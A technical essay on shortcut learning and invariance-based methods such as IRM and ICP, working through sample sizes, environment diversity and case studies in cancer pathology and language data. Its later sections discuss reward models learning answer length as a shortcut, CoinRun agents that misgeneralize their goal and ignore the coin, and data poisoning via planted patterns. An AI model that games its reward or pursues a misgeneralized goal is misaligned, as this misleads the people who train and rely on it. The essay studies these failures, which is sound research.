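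In deployment, using C alone gives a smaller error than combining it with G if G agrees with the label less than about 70% of the time. For accuracy, the threshold is 75%, because the sign of the combined score always matches G.

Preferring the invariant predictor that uses the fewest cues, or the weakest ones, doesn't solve this problem in general. C and G each use one cue, so counting cues doesn't separate them. Preferring the weaker cue selects the right predictor in world 1 but the wrong one in world 2.

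### Does stable mean causal?

A feature can pass the invariance test without being a cause of the label. The original argument shows only that the label's direct causes, taken together, pass. In world 1, for example, G is perfectly stable across environments but is an effect of the label.

The reverse inference also assumes that every link between the label and a non-causal cue changes in at least one environment. According to Wang and Veitch, several works on causal invariance, including the one that introduced ICP, satisfy this assumption by considering all environments that interventions on variables other than the label could produce. In one such environment, G is assigned at random. A positive G would then go with a positive label half the time instead of 85% of the time, so G would fail the invariance test.

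The assumption is about the environments considered in the theory, but the developer has only those in the data. Two hospitals that stamp their X-rays by the same procedure do not provide an intervention on the stamp, even if a theorem assumes one. Anyone who claims that a cue is causal because it is stable should be able to name an environment in which the cue would have changed if it were only an effect.

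Finding causes may also be the wrong aim. Wang and Veitch describe a model that 11 clinics in Thailand used to screen photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels caused by diabetes. The damaged vessels in the photograph are an effect of the disease, and the model should use them to detect it. A method that kept only the causes of the label would discard this core feature.

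In the same example, room lighting affects the brightness of the photograph, and staff might leave the light on more often for patients with poor eyesight. Brightness would then help predict the disease. Wang and Veitch let the strength of this habit vary between clinics, and an invariance method can detect that variation. If the habit were equally strong in all 11 clinics, brightness would be a global shortcut.

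Under Wang and Veitch's definition, a feature of the photograph is truly invariant if it would have stayed the same had the lighting been different. Vessel damage meets this definition, but brightness does not. They prove that every truly invariant feature satisfies one of the three distributional conditions listed above, and that the causal structure of the problem determines which one. Passing the matching test is therefore necessary for true invariance, but it is not sufficient, because brightness in the 11 identical clinics would pass without being invariant.

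### Is a stable cue safe to use?

A more practical objection is that it may not matter whether G is a shortcut. If G has agreed with the label 85% of the time in every hospital so far, a model that uses it will do well in the next hospital too.

Li's model separates attraction to a shortcut, adoption of its rule, and failure in deployment, which people often conflate. It has one core feature and one shortcut, both binary, and uses a logistic classifier trained with a mild penalty on large weights.

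*Attraction* requires little correlation between the shortcut and the label. If the core feature predicts the label perfectly, any positive average correlation in training, short of a perfect one, gives the shortcut a positive weight. But the core feature's weight stays larger, so the classifier makes no errors in any environment. Where the shortcut reverses, the classifier is only less confident.

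*Adoption* requires a noisy core feature. If the shortcut's average training correlation exceeds the core feature's, $\bar\rho > \gamma$, the classifier follows the shortcut whenever the two cues disagree. G and C meet this condition, at 0.7 and 0.5. Only the average over the training environments matters, so ordinary training treats a constant shortcut the same as a varying one with an equal average.

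*Failure* depends on the deployment data as well. Let $\rho$ be the shortcut's correlation with the label there. A classifier that has adopted the shortcut has an error rate that exceeds that of the core feature by

$$\frac{\gamma - \rho}{2}.$$

If G agrees with the label 80% of the time in deployment, then $\rho = 0.6$ and the error rate from following G is five percentage points lower than from following C. At 70% agreement, it is five points higher. At 40%, a model that follows G is wrong in 60% of cases, which is worse than guessing.

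Li illustrates this with simulations in which $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\bar\rho = 0.80$. Li tests the same trained classifiers in two deployment settings, with shortcut correlations of 0.70 and −0.30. A classifier that follows the shortcut has an expected error rate of 15% in the first setting and 65% in the second, whereas one that follows the core feature would have 22.5% in both. The training data are identical, so no measurement on them could be used to predict which outcome will occur. These simulations check the formulas in a small artificial model and are not evidence about how often real shortcuts fail.

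Wang and Veitch ask whether a predictor carries over to a new environment when its features are truly invariant in their sense. Even then, the answer depends on the causal structure.

| Causal structure | Example | What true invariance guarantees in a new environment |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs include causes and effects of the label, and the invariant part consists of the causes | Predicting a disease from a large set of medical tests | The predictor remains the best one based on the invariant features |
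| The label produces the inputs | Detecting retinopathy in a photograph | The average loss changes only as far as the mix of labels changes |
| A hidden factor influences both the label and the inputs, and its effect on the label changes | Predicting whether readers will find a review helpful | Nothing without further assumptions |

For the second row, we can calculate how much the loss could rise. If half the training patients have the disease but only 20% of patients at a new clinic do, healthy patients count 1.6 times as much in the average loss as before, and ill patients 0.4 times as much, so the loss can rise to at most 1.6 times its old value. If the mix of labels stays the same, the loss does not change.

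The guarantee does not protect the score based on C and G. When G reverses, half the labels are still positive, but the error rises from 0.44 in training to 1.87. The guarantee covers features that the changing factor does not affect, and an invariance test cannot establish that G is one of them.

To defend using G, a developer therefore has to argue that whatever keeps its agreement at 85% in the training hospitals will also operate where the model is deployed. For example, if the agreement comes from scanner software that every hospital in the network runs, the argument is reasonable until a hospital replaces that software.

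## Checking whether the environments vary enough

Passing an invariance test is evidence against a shortcut only if the test could have detected that shortcut in the environments used. Lopez-Paz calls IRM doubly underspecified because a developer sees only some of the possible environments and only finitely many examples from each. Either limit can keep the test from detecting a shortcut. Collecting more cases from the same hospitals adds examples but no new environments.

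### How many cases a difference requires

For a named yes-or-no cue, an analyst can calculate the sample size in advance. Suppose the cue agrees with the label at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ in two environments. A test at the 5% level detects the difference in 80% of samples if each environment has about

$$n \approx 7.85 \cdot \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The factor 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the normal quantiles for a two-sided 5% level and 80% power.

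| Agreement rates | Cases needed per environment |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 |
| 85% and 80% | 900 |
| 85% and 83% | 5,300 |
| 85% and 84% | 20,600 |

Because the difference is squared in the denominator, a difference half as large needs roughly four times as many cases. A shortcut that varies by only one percentage point will therefore usually pass. With 1,000 cases per environment, the test rejects such a shortcut 9% of the time, compared with 5% for a constant one. The rejection rate rises to 23% for a two-point difference and 84% for a five-point difference.

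A small difference between training environments can still matter because it may grow later. If one hospital has just begun to replace its scanners, a cue from the old scanners might agree with the label in 84% of cases there instead of 85%. Once the hospital has replaced them all, the agreement could fall to 50%.

Testing more cues raises the number of cases needed only slowly. With 1,000 cues and a correction for multiple tests, telling 90% from 80% takes about 600 cases per environment instead of 200. Zhou and colleagues give a general bound of the same form for screening features by their correlation with the label, in which the number of cases needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features and with the inverse square of the difference to be detected.

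Very large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 cases per environment, the test will usually reject the core feature C if its agreement rates differ by about half a percentage point, and slightly inconsistent labelling could cause a difference that small. Reporting the estimated difference with its confidence interval is therefore better than reporting only a pass or a fail.

### Measuring diversity feature by feature

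Zhou and colleagues measure environment diversity with a separation parameter, $\gamma$. For each shortcut feature $j$, take its average value among cases whose core features have the value $x$. This average may differ between environments, and $\Delta_j(x)$ is the gap between the highest and the lowest. Then

$$\gamma = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \Delta_j(X_{\text{core}})^2\Big]}.$$

In the running example, the average of A among cases with a positive C is 0.4 in environment 1 and 0.3 in environment 2. The average of G is 0.35 in both. The signs reverse when C is negative, so the largest gap is 0.1 for either sign of C. Therefore $\gamma = 0.1$, entirely because of A. Since the definition takes the maximum over shortcuts, a positive $\gamma$ only shows that at least one shortcut varies.

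Calculating $\gamma$ also requires knowing which features are core. Zhou and colleagues propose a practical substitute that doesn't require this knowledge. They suggest calculating each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, finding the range of each feature's correlations, and taking the median of those ranges.

| Cue | Correlation, environment 1 | Correlation, environment 2 | Range |
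|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The median here is zero, even though A varies a good deal. If the data contained five cues like A, the median would be 0.2, but G would still be constant. High diversity in one shortcut doesn't imply diversity in another, so the analyst should look at the individual ranges as well as a summary. However, even the individual ranges don't distinguish C from G.

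Sampling noise also inflates the ranges, especially when there are many environments. With ten hospitals and 1,000 cases from each, a constant G would typically show a range of about 0.07. With 200 cases from each, it would be about 0.16, not far below the true range of A. The analyst can find the range that noise alone produces by shuffling the environment labels at random and recalculating.

### When shortcuts vary together

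The environments may be inadequate even if every shortcut varies. Suppose A is now a continuous measurement equal to the label times some strength, plus noise that always has variance 1. Suppose also that there is a second environment-dependent shortcut, B, of the same kind.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Strength of B | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Strength of 3A + 2B | 3.2 | 3.2 |

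A and B each fail the invariance test when tested alone with enough data. The combination 3A + 2B passes because B's gain between environments exactly offsets A's loss. It predicts a balanced yes-or-no label correctly 81% of the time in both environments, compared with 75% for C. A network that learns its own representation can find this combination.

Zhou and colleagues detect such combinations with an environment-difference matrix. Let the vector $\mu_e$ list the strengths of all the shortcuts in environment $e$. The matrix is

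$$\mathcal{F} = \sum_{e < e'} (\mu_e - \mu_{e'})(\mu_e - \mu_{e'})^\top .$$

Its rank is the number of independent directions in which the strengths vary. Zhou and colleagues study a linear model with Gaussian noise and $d$ feature dimensions, of which $k$ are core. They prove that if the rank is $d-k$, the number of shortcut dimensions, then the core features are the only $k$-dimensional part of the data that satisfies the invariance condition, apart from coincidental cancellations.

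With A and B, the strengths differ by 0.2 and −0.3, a single direction, so the rank is 1 where 2 is needed. For A and G in the running example, the analogous matrix is

$$\mathcal{F} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which also has rank 1. Here the direction without variation is G itself.

If no shortcut varies, $\mathcal{F}$ is zero. This is the zero-diversity case mentioned earlier, in which every environment has the same distribution, so the core features can't be identified at any sample size.

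The rank can be at most the number of environments minus one, so the condition requires at least $d-k+1$ environments. The condition is sufficient, but Zhou and colleagues note that fewer environments can be enough if the shortcuts vary in a more structured way.

### How many environments linear IRM needs

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* gives a matching lower bound for IRM with a linear representation. It assumes a yes-or-no label, Gaussian features, unlimited data from each of $E$ environments, and $d_e$ shortcut dimensions whose strengths and noise levels differ between environments.

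- If $E > d_e$, any linear representation that satisfies IRM's constraint and has predictive value ignores the shortcuts, provided the environments meet a "non-degeneracy" condition.
- If $E \le d_e$ and the strength vectors are linearly independent, some representation that uses shortcuts satisfies the constraint too, and its loss is lower than that of the best predictor based on core features alone. IRM then prefers the shortcuts.

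The proof of the second part generalizes the example with A and B. It uses a weighted sum of shortcuts whose average, given the label, is proportional to its noise variance in every environment, so the best classifier for the sum is the same in all of them. Each environment adds one equation, and each shortcut dimension adds one unknown weight, so a solution exists as long as the environments don't outnumber the shortcut dimensions. If A and B both had strength 0.5 in a third environment, 3A + 2B would have strength 2.5 there and would no longer match the other environments.

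A simulation in the same paper used three core features and six shortcuts. The core features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the shortcuts allowed nearly perfect accuracy as long as they held. With up to six environments, IRM did about as badly as ERM when the shortcuts reversed, although it occasionally found the invariant solution with six. With more than six, it did much better. The researchers had to tune the penalty weight and learning rate carefully to get this result.

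With too few environments, a predictor can do without core features entirely. In a second set of simulations, a predictor using only shortcuts satisfied the constraint and outperformed one using the core features until there were roughly $d_e - d_c$ environments, where $d_e$ and $d_c$ are the numbers of shortcut and core dimensions. With 100 shortcut dimensions and 10 core ones, that would be about 90 environments.

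The successes on Colored MNIST are consistent with these numbers because the dataset has only one shortcut, so two environments already exceed the number of shortcut dimensions. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem on the number of environments pessimistic and report that two were often enough in their experiments. A developer with photographs from two hospitals and an unknown number of shortcuts can't assume that two will be enough.

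Other methods need fewer environments under stronger assumptions. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) compares features class by class, which reduces the requirement to $\lceil d_s/k \rceil + 1$ environments for $d_s$ shortcut dimensions and $k$ classes. With 100 shortcut dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 instead of 101. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that needs a number of environments proportional only to the logarithm of $d_s$. In each round, the algorithm takes a new small group of environments and keeps only the features whose averages and covariances given the label match across that group. A combination of shortcuts that happens to match in one group is unlikely to match in the next.

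None of these results helps with a global shortcut. Chen and colleagues rule one out by assuming that the shortcuts' covariances contain independent random noise in every environment. The non-degeneracy condition for IRM also rules one out, though less visibly. It requires that no environment's strength vector be a weighted average of the others', where weights may be negative but must sum to one. If G has strength 0.7 everywhere, the strength vectors for A and G all lie on one straight line, so with three or more environments at least one vector is such an average. The condition is therefore mild only if every shortcut's strength can vary.

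### Predictors that are invariant only near the training data

For nonlinear representations, even a large number of environments may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves this by constructing a representation that passes on only the core features near the training environments, but also passes on the shortcuts everywhere else.

In high dimensions, nearly all the training data fall in the first region. With 100 shortcut dimensions and one choice of the region's size, the predictor differs from the ideal one on at most about four training examples in a million. Its IRM penalty is therefore almost zero, and no realistic sample would reveal the difference. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, almost every case falls in the second region, where the predictor matches ERM's. If the shortcuts reverse strongly enough there, the predictor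 can be wrong in about 97% of cases.

The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and can have a lower training loss than the ideal one, but not that training a real network would produce it. Still, it limits what a developer can conclude from the number of environments, because a nonlinear model's behaviour at the training sites doesn't determine its behaviour at a very different site. The paper adds that ERM could be expected to do just as well if the training environments covered the whole range of possible conditions.

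### The critical sample size

When the environments do vary in every necessary direction, the remaining question is how much data the analyst needs. For their linear model, Zhou and colleagues derive a critical number of cases per environment,

$$n^* \propto \frac{k(d-k)}{|\mathcal{E}|\,\gamma^2},$$

where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. With more than twice $n^*$ cases, some method recovers the core features with an error that shrinks as the data grow. With fewer than half, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. The inverse square is the same as in the sample-size formula for two agreement rates. Reducing $\gamma$ from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies $n^*$ by 36, whereas doubling the number of environments only halves the cases needed from each.

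The formula assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathcal{F}$, which measures variation in the least varied direction, is at least proportional to $\gamma^2$. The running example violates this assumption because $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the smallest eigenvalue is zero. With $k=1$, $d=3$ and two environments, the formula still gives the number of cases needed as 100 times an unknown constant, but no number of cases would expose G.

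In simulations, Zhou and colleagues changed one factor at a time and recorded what share of the features a method selected were truly core.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Separation $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Cases per environment from 200 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Core features from 8 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

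By default, four of the 20 features were core, so choosing at random would give an accuracy of 0.20. The method did no better than that at $\gamma=0.1$.

The default also had only four environments, whereas the rank condition would require 17 for 16 shortcut features. The methods probably still got perfect scores because they chose among separate columns and did not have to rule out combinations like 3A + 2B. An analyst with named features therefore often needs far fewer environments than a developer who trains a representation.

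### When the search itself is too hard

Even with diverse environments and enough data, a method may fail because the search takes too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search finds the core feature from a moderate (polynomial) number of samples. If a certain assumption holds, no fast algorithm can do the same.

In these problems, a hidden combination of a few features predicts the label, and one additional feature is a shortcut whose strength varies. Zhou and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm can find the hidden combination. Their motivation comes from results on the planted clique problem, which is to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a random network, but they say they don't derive the assumption from those results.

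The shortcut in this construction is easy to detect because its covariance with the label changes between environments. The core feature is hard to find, whereas in the NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues, the difficulty comes from the invariance requirement itself.

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many samples as exhaustive search. They suggest that a practical sign of this difficulty is that results keep improving when the developer uses more computation on the same data. The barrier is a worst case, and they list conditions under which fast methods work, such as when core and shortcut features are uncorrelated within each environment.

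### Benchmarks at low and high diversity

Zhou and colleagues also compared ERM and IRM on Colored MNIST and two other image data sets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognize blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, the shortcut is the background. GroupDRO minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group and requires a group label for each example. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

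| Data set | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 54 | 76 |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61 | 84 |
| CelebA | ERM | 76 | 89 |
| CelebA | IRM | 82 | 90 |
| CelebA | GroupDRO | 85 | 91 |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68 | 84 |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74 | 86 |
| Waterbirds | GroupDRO | 79 | 87 |

Every method does better at high diversity, but the comparison has a confounder. For CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means reducing the shortcut's shared bias from 0.9 to zero. That makes the shortcut less useful to every method, and ERM gains the most. IRM's lead over ERM falls from six points to one on CelebA and to two on Waterbirds. If diversity mainly made IRM's penalty more effective, the lead should have grown.

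Colored MNIST has a similar problem. The researchers control diversity through the gap between environments in how often colour disagrees with the label, and the high setting is a gap of 0.8. With two environments of equal size, colour then agrees with the label in 40% to 60% of the pooled images, so using it does little to reduce the average loss that ERM minimises.

In the low setting for Colored MNIST, the relation between colour and label does not vary at all across environments. IRM still beat ERM, with 61.0% against 54.0% in the worst group and 83.5% against 82.0% overall. The worst-group lead is larger than the variation between random seeds.

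This is consistent with the theorem that the data cannot identify the core feature. Two training methods can produce different predictors from the same data, and one may happen to rely less on colour. The environments contained no sign that colour is a shortcut, so the lead must come from something else, such as the penalty's effect on training with only 2,000 images. Zhou and colleagues don't isolate the cause. In a task where colour was the core feature, relying less on it would be a disadvantage.

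IRM leads ERM in the worst group by eight points at high diversity and by seven at zero diversity. Much of the lead at high diversity may therefore have the same unexplained source as the lead at zero. Developers can check for this on their own data by assigning examples to environments at random and training IRM again. Any lead over ERM that remains does not come from invariance.

Sample size mattered in these experiments too. With 500 training images and a colour difference of 0.4, IRM's accuracy was 10 points below that of a model trained on greyscale images. With 2,000 images, it was 2 points below.

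### Applying the diagnostics to a trained network

Images have no named features, so Zhou and colleagues calculate the median correlation range on the features in the last hidden layer of an ERM network. From low to high diversity, it rose from 0.12 to 0.45 for Colored MNIST, from 0.18 to 0.38 for CelebA, and from 0.22 to 0.42 for Waterbirds. Colour did not vary at all in the low-diversity Colored MNIST data, so a small positive value is not evidence of useful variation.

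The measure must be computed on an ERM network, where a low value suggests that the environments are too similar. In a penalized model, a low value can mean that training has removed a varying shortcut. When Zhou and colleagues tracked the measure during IRM training on Colored MNIST, it fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%.

Zhou and colleagues recommend starting with this measurement. If the value is small, the developer should look for more diverse environments before collecting more cases from the existing ones. If it is large, the developer should estimate $n^*$ and compare it with the available data. They describe this procedure as a heuristic, and it has the same weakness as the median, since a large value can come from shortcuts other than the one that matters.

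Environments can also look very different without varying in the way invariance testing needs. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* includes a version of Colored MNIST with pure covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between environments but the relationship between inputs and labels stays the same. IRM and ERM had similar test errors on this version, with training sets of 1,000 to 60,000 images.

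Generating additional environments by calculation has the same limit. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* proposes increasing diversity by taking a weighted combination of the existing environments' penalties, where the weights can be negative. In the running example, giving environment 2 a weight of 2 and environment 1 a weight of −1 imitates an environment where A agrees with the label 70% of the time. G would still agree 85% of the time, because extrapolating from two equal rates gives the same rate.

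The environments used for the final evaluation need the same check. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) finds that a poor choice of test environments can make a model seem invariant when it is not, and recommends testing on a diverse set of them. If a cue is known, the developer can vary how often it agrees with the label in steps, from the training rate down to a full reversal, and record accuracy at each step. None of these measurements can show whether a cue varied if nobody has identified it. In that case, the developer has to know how the data was produced and which parts of that process were the same in every environment.

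## Where constant shortcuts come from

A shortcut has the same strength in every environment if its cause is the same in every environment. The cause may be a fact of nature, a routine that all the sites follow, the instructions given to annotators, or the design of the training tasks. A developer who knows about such a cause can suspect a global shortcut even if no test has detected it.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes two origins of shortcuts. A *world-induced* correlation exists in reality, as when water birds spend more time on water. A *sampling-induced* correlation exists only in the data set, for example because photographers signed their pictures of water birds but not those of land birds. A larger or more representative sample can remove the correlation between signature and label, but not the one between water and label. A sampling-induced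 correlation is constant across environments only if they all share the step that caused it. This is common, because a single web scraper or annotation company often supplies the whole data set.

### Co-occurrence in the world

Sequencing a tumour is expensive, so researchers have trained models to predict mutations from ordinary microscope slides, including BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer. Tumours with a BRAF mutation often have microsatellite instability (MSI), an accumulation of errors in short repeated stretches of DNA. MSI tends to change how a tumour looks, for example by attracting many immune cells, so a model can partly predict BRAF mutations by recognising MSI.

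Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined this kind of problem in more than 8,000 patient samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) summarizes their study, which appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*. The models' accuracy fell substantially when they were tested within a single group, such as patients whose tumours had microsatellite instability or patients with high-grade breast cancer. For some biomarkers the models scored just over 80%, while tumour grade alone, which pathologists already record, gave about 75%.

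Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, trained a model on slides from 731 patients in three cohorts to predict MSI and many mutations at once, including BRAF. They tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts, and then on 536 patients from two public data sets. In the first test, the AUC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. Among patients without MSI, the AUCs for the mutations they examined were only 0.60 to 0.70. BRAF scores also tended to be too low for tumours with the mutation but no MSI, and too high for tumours with MSI but no mutation, as expected if the model used MSI as a shortcut.

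Removing MSI from the list of training targets barely changed the AUC for BRAF, which went from 0.83 to 0.82 in one test cohort and from 0.77 to 0.76 in the other. MSI was still detectable in the tissue, so the model could still use it as a cue.

Gustav and colleagues examined co-occurrence in the five sequenced cohorts together. BRAF mutations clustered with MSI, and patients from all five cohorts were spread across the genetic clusters. This suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to one cohort, though a separate co-occurrence rate for each would be stronger evidence. Some co-occurrence patterns do vary between cohorts. In one public data set of 426 patients, up to 19 tumours had both MSI and a KRAS mutation. The other public data set, of 110 patients, had no such tumours, although the same rate would have given about five.

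Cohorts can differ widely without exposing this shortcut. The share of tumours with MSI ranged from 7% to 35% across the seven cohorts. Suppose, for illustration, that in every cohort 50% of tumours with MSI have a BRAF mutation and 6% of the others do. The last column of the table shows the AUC of a model that recognises MSI perfectly and uses nothing else.

| Tumours with MSI | Tumours with a BRAF mutation | BRAF mutation, given MSI | AUC from MSI alone |
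|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 9% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 15% | 13% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 35% | 21% | 50% | 0.80 |

MSI passes the invariance test because the chance of a mutation given MSI is the same in every row, even though the AUC varies between cohorts. If MSI were the only candidate feature, ICP would select it, because BRAF mutations are more common in some cohorts than in others, so the empty set fails the test.

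Dividing the data by hospital, country or scanner would not reveal this shortcut as long as the biology is the same everywhere. A model that relies on MSI would be exposed by dividing the data by MSI status, or by testing on a cohort in which MSI has a different cause. Tumours in Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition, typically have MSI but rarely carry the common BRAF mutation, so the link between MSI and the mutation would be much weaker in a hereditary cancer clinic.

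Whether MSI should count as a shortcut here is debatable. Gustav and colleagues describe its appearance as part of an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder, and they think such models are useful for deciding which patients to test further. A stable co-occurrence may be enough for that purpose, but it isn't enough if the prediction replaces the molecular test, because the model is least reliable for patients whose tumours have only one of the two conditions. In the test cohorts of Gustav and colleagues, 39 patients had a BRAF mutation without MSI. Minhas likewise argues that current models should not replace molecular testing.

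A model can perform well on outside data and still rely on a shortcut. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning*, published in 2023, rated BRAF prediction as clinical-grade on a large external cohort. This result shows that the model works on new patients, but a model relying on microsatellite instability (MSI) could also do well on them if MSI and BRAF mutations occur together in that cohort too.

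### A shared collection or treatment routine

Medical images often contain traces of what staff already knew or had done. The surgical ink mentioned earlier is a trace of a doctor's judgement. It becomes a global shortcut if all clinics follow the same guideline for marking lesions.

A chest drain on an X-ray is a trace of treatment for a collapsed lung, so it accompanies the diagnosis on X-rays taken after doctors insert it. Most hospitals treat the condition in much the same way, so dividing the X-rays by hospital may change this relation little. Dividing them into those taken before and after treatment would change it completely, because untreated patients have no drain. A diagnosis from the X-ray is also most useful for these untreated patients.

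A trace that appears everywhere is not necessarily a shortcut. In the slides used by Gustav and colleagues, pathologists had drawn pen marks on most samples to highlight tumours or other areas. The researchers inspected heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction, and the 20 most influential image tiles per target in 25 cases. The model rarely used the pen marks, probably because the pathologists followed no common protocol, so the marks carried little information about which mutation a tumour had. The marks would have been far more informative if the pathologists had circled only the tumours they suspected of having MSI.

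This evidence is limited because, as Gustav and colleagues note, the model did occasionally attend to the marks, and heatmaps do not capture cues spread over the whole slide. Scanning some slides before anyone writes on them would provide an environment without the marks, but comparing laboratories that all mark their slides the same way would not.

Other traces come from how samples are handled. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, describes a study that used tissue microarrays, which hold small pieces of tissue from many patients on one glass slide. The researchers treated the research project, the slide and the patient's spot on it as possible sources of bias. They could train their model to discard information about these variables because someone had recorded them. If every laboratory put the suspected positives in the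 first row of the slide, splitting the data by laboratory would not reveal a shortcut based on position, but splitting it by row might.

The same problem arises outside medicine. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* mentions a model that was meant to predict the quality of sheet metal from the forces applied to it but relied on production speed. If the factory sets the speed by the same rule on every shift, comparing shifts will not reveal the shortcut. An engineer would have to run some jobs at speeds that break the rule.

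Some constant shortcuts are deliberate. An attacker can poison a data set by adding a pattern that always accompanies one label, and a developer can add a watermark to prove ownership of a model. Either can apply the pattern equally to every environment. Splitting the data by the source of each file may expose a pattern that one contributor added, but not one added after all the files were combined.

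### A shared labelling process

An invariance test compares features with recorded labels, which may differ from the truth. If the people or instruments that produce the labels make the same systematic error in every environment, any feature that predicts the error will look stable.

Gustav and colleagues' five main cohorts came from different studies, but one centralised process sequenced up to 356 genes in all of them. This makes the labels comparable, which is usually an advantage. But if the process tended to miss mutations in samples containing little tumour tissue, the amount of tumour on a slide would help to predict the label in all five cohorts, and comparing them could not show that the sequencing process was the cause. The problem would be more likely to show up in the two public data sets, whose molecular data came from elsewhere.

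According to the 2026 review, laboratories may determine MSI by staining proteins, by copying and measuring stretches of DNA, or by sequencing, and researchers may instead take the label from clinical reports. Two methods can disagree even if both work properly, because they measure different biological properties. This disagreement is another reason a core feature can fail an invariance test.

Language data have similar problems. In language inference, a model judges how two sentences relate, for example whether they contradict each other. The data sets often contain sentences that people wrote on request. Someone asked to contradict "A man is sleeping" can write "A man is not sleeping". If many writers do this, the word "not" predicts a contradiction, and a model can guess the answer without reading the first sentence.

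The habit comes from the instructions writers receive, not from the subject of the text. If the same writers receive the same instructions for news, fiction and telephone conversations, the habit will barely vary between genres. This may be one reason IRM helped little in the 2021 study mentioned earlier, which used ordinary text genres as environments. Sentences that people wrote for another purpose and annotators labelled afterwards would be a more informative environment.

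The same can happen when people compare answers from a chatbot. Developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which predicts the answer that people would prefer. Suppose the raters cannot tell which answer is better in 40% of pairs, and in those pairs choose the longer one 80% of the time. In the remaining pairs they choose the better answer, which is the longer one half the time. The longer answer then wins in

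$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 62\%$$

of all pairs. If this holds for every topic, length is a global shortcut when the topics are the environments.

Suppose a second group of raters has more time, so they are unsure in only 10% of pairs. If length and quality are unrelated in the pairs where the raters are unsure, the agreement rates are as follows.

| Cue | Hurried raters | Careful raters |
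|---|---|---|
| The answer is longer | 62% | 53% |
| The answer is better | 80% | 95% |

About 470 comparisons from each group would usually be enough to detect the change in length, according to the sample-size formula given earlier. But quality, the core feature, changes even more, so the test would reject it along with the shortcut.

The direction of the change is more informative than the test's rejection of invariance. When raters take more care, quality predicts their choice better and length predicts it worse. A split by labelling method can therefore help a developer decide which cue to keep, but only if there is independent reason to trust one method more, such as experts having had unlimited time. Length may also be a partly legitimate cue, since a longer answer can contain useful information that the shorter one lacks.

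### A shared design of training tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. Developers often generate the practice tasks automatically, so one line of code can create the same shortcut in all of them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and is rewarded for getting past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but always put the coin against the wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. They use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to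 pursue the wrong goal.

In this case the coin is the core feature, and the right-hand end of the level is a shortcut completely correlated with it. Dividing the 100,000 levels into environments by layout, difficulty or type of enemy would not separate the two cues, because both lead to the reward in every level. Separating them would require levels with the coin somewhere else.

The researchers made the end wall passable, which showed more exactly what the agents had learned. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, the agent moved straight through and kept going right. The network's critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, and the presence of a visible coin made no discernible difference. One fixed feature of the design had thus produced two shortcuts in the same network, "move right" and "reach the wall".

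An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, so its success rate needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that only moved and jumped to the right. With so many levels, the difference is too large to be chance, but the researchers think it plausible that the trained agent was just better at avoiding obstacles. They also saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

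Armstrong and colleagues then let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins, without reward. Their company's proprietary algorithm used these levels to produce two possible goals, and a person could choose the right one by comparing two images. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Outsiders cannot easily check a proprietary method, but the original training lacked both levels that separated the coin from the wall and a person who knew which one mattered.

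### How much variation is enough

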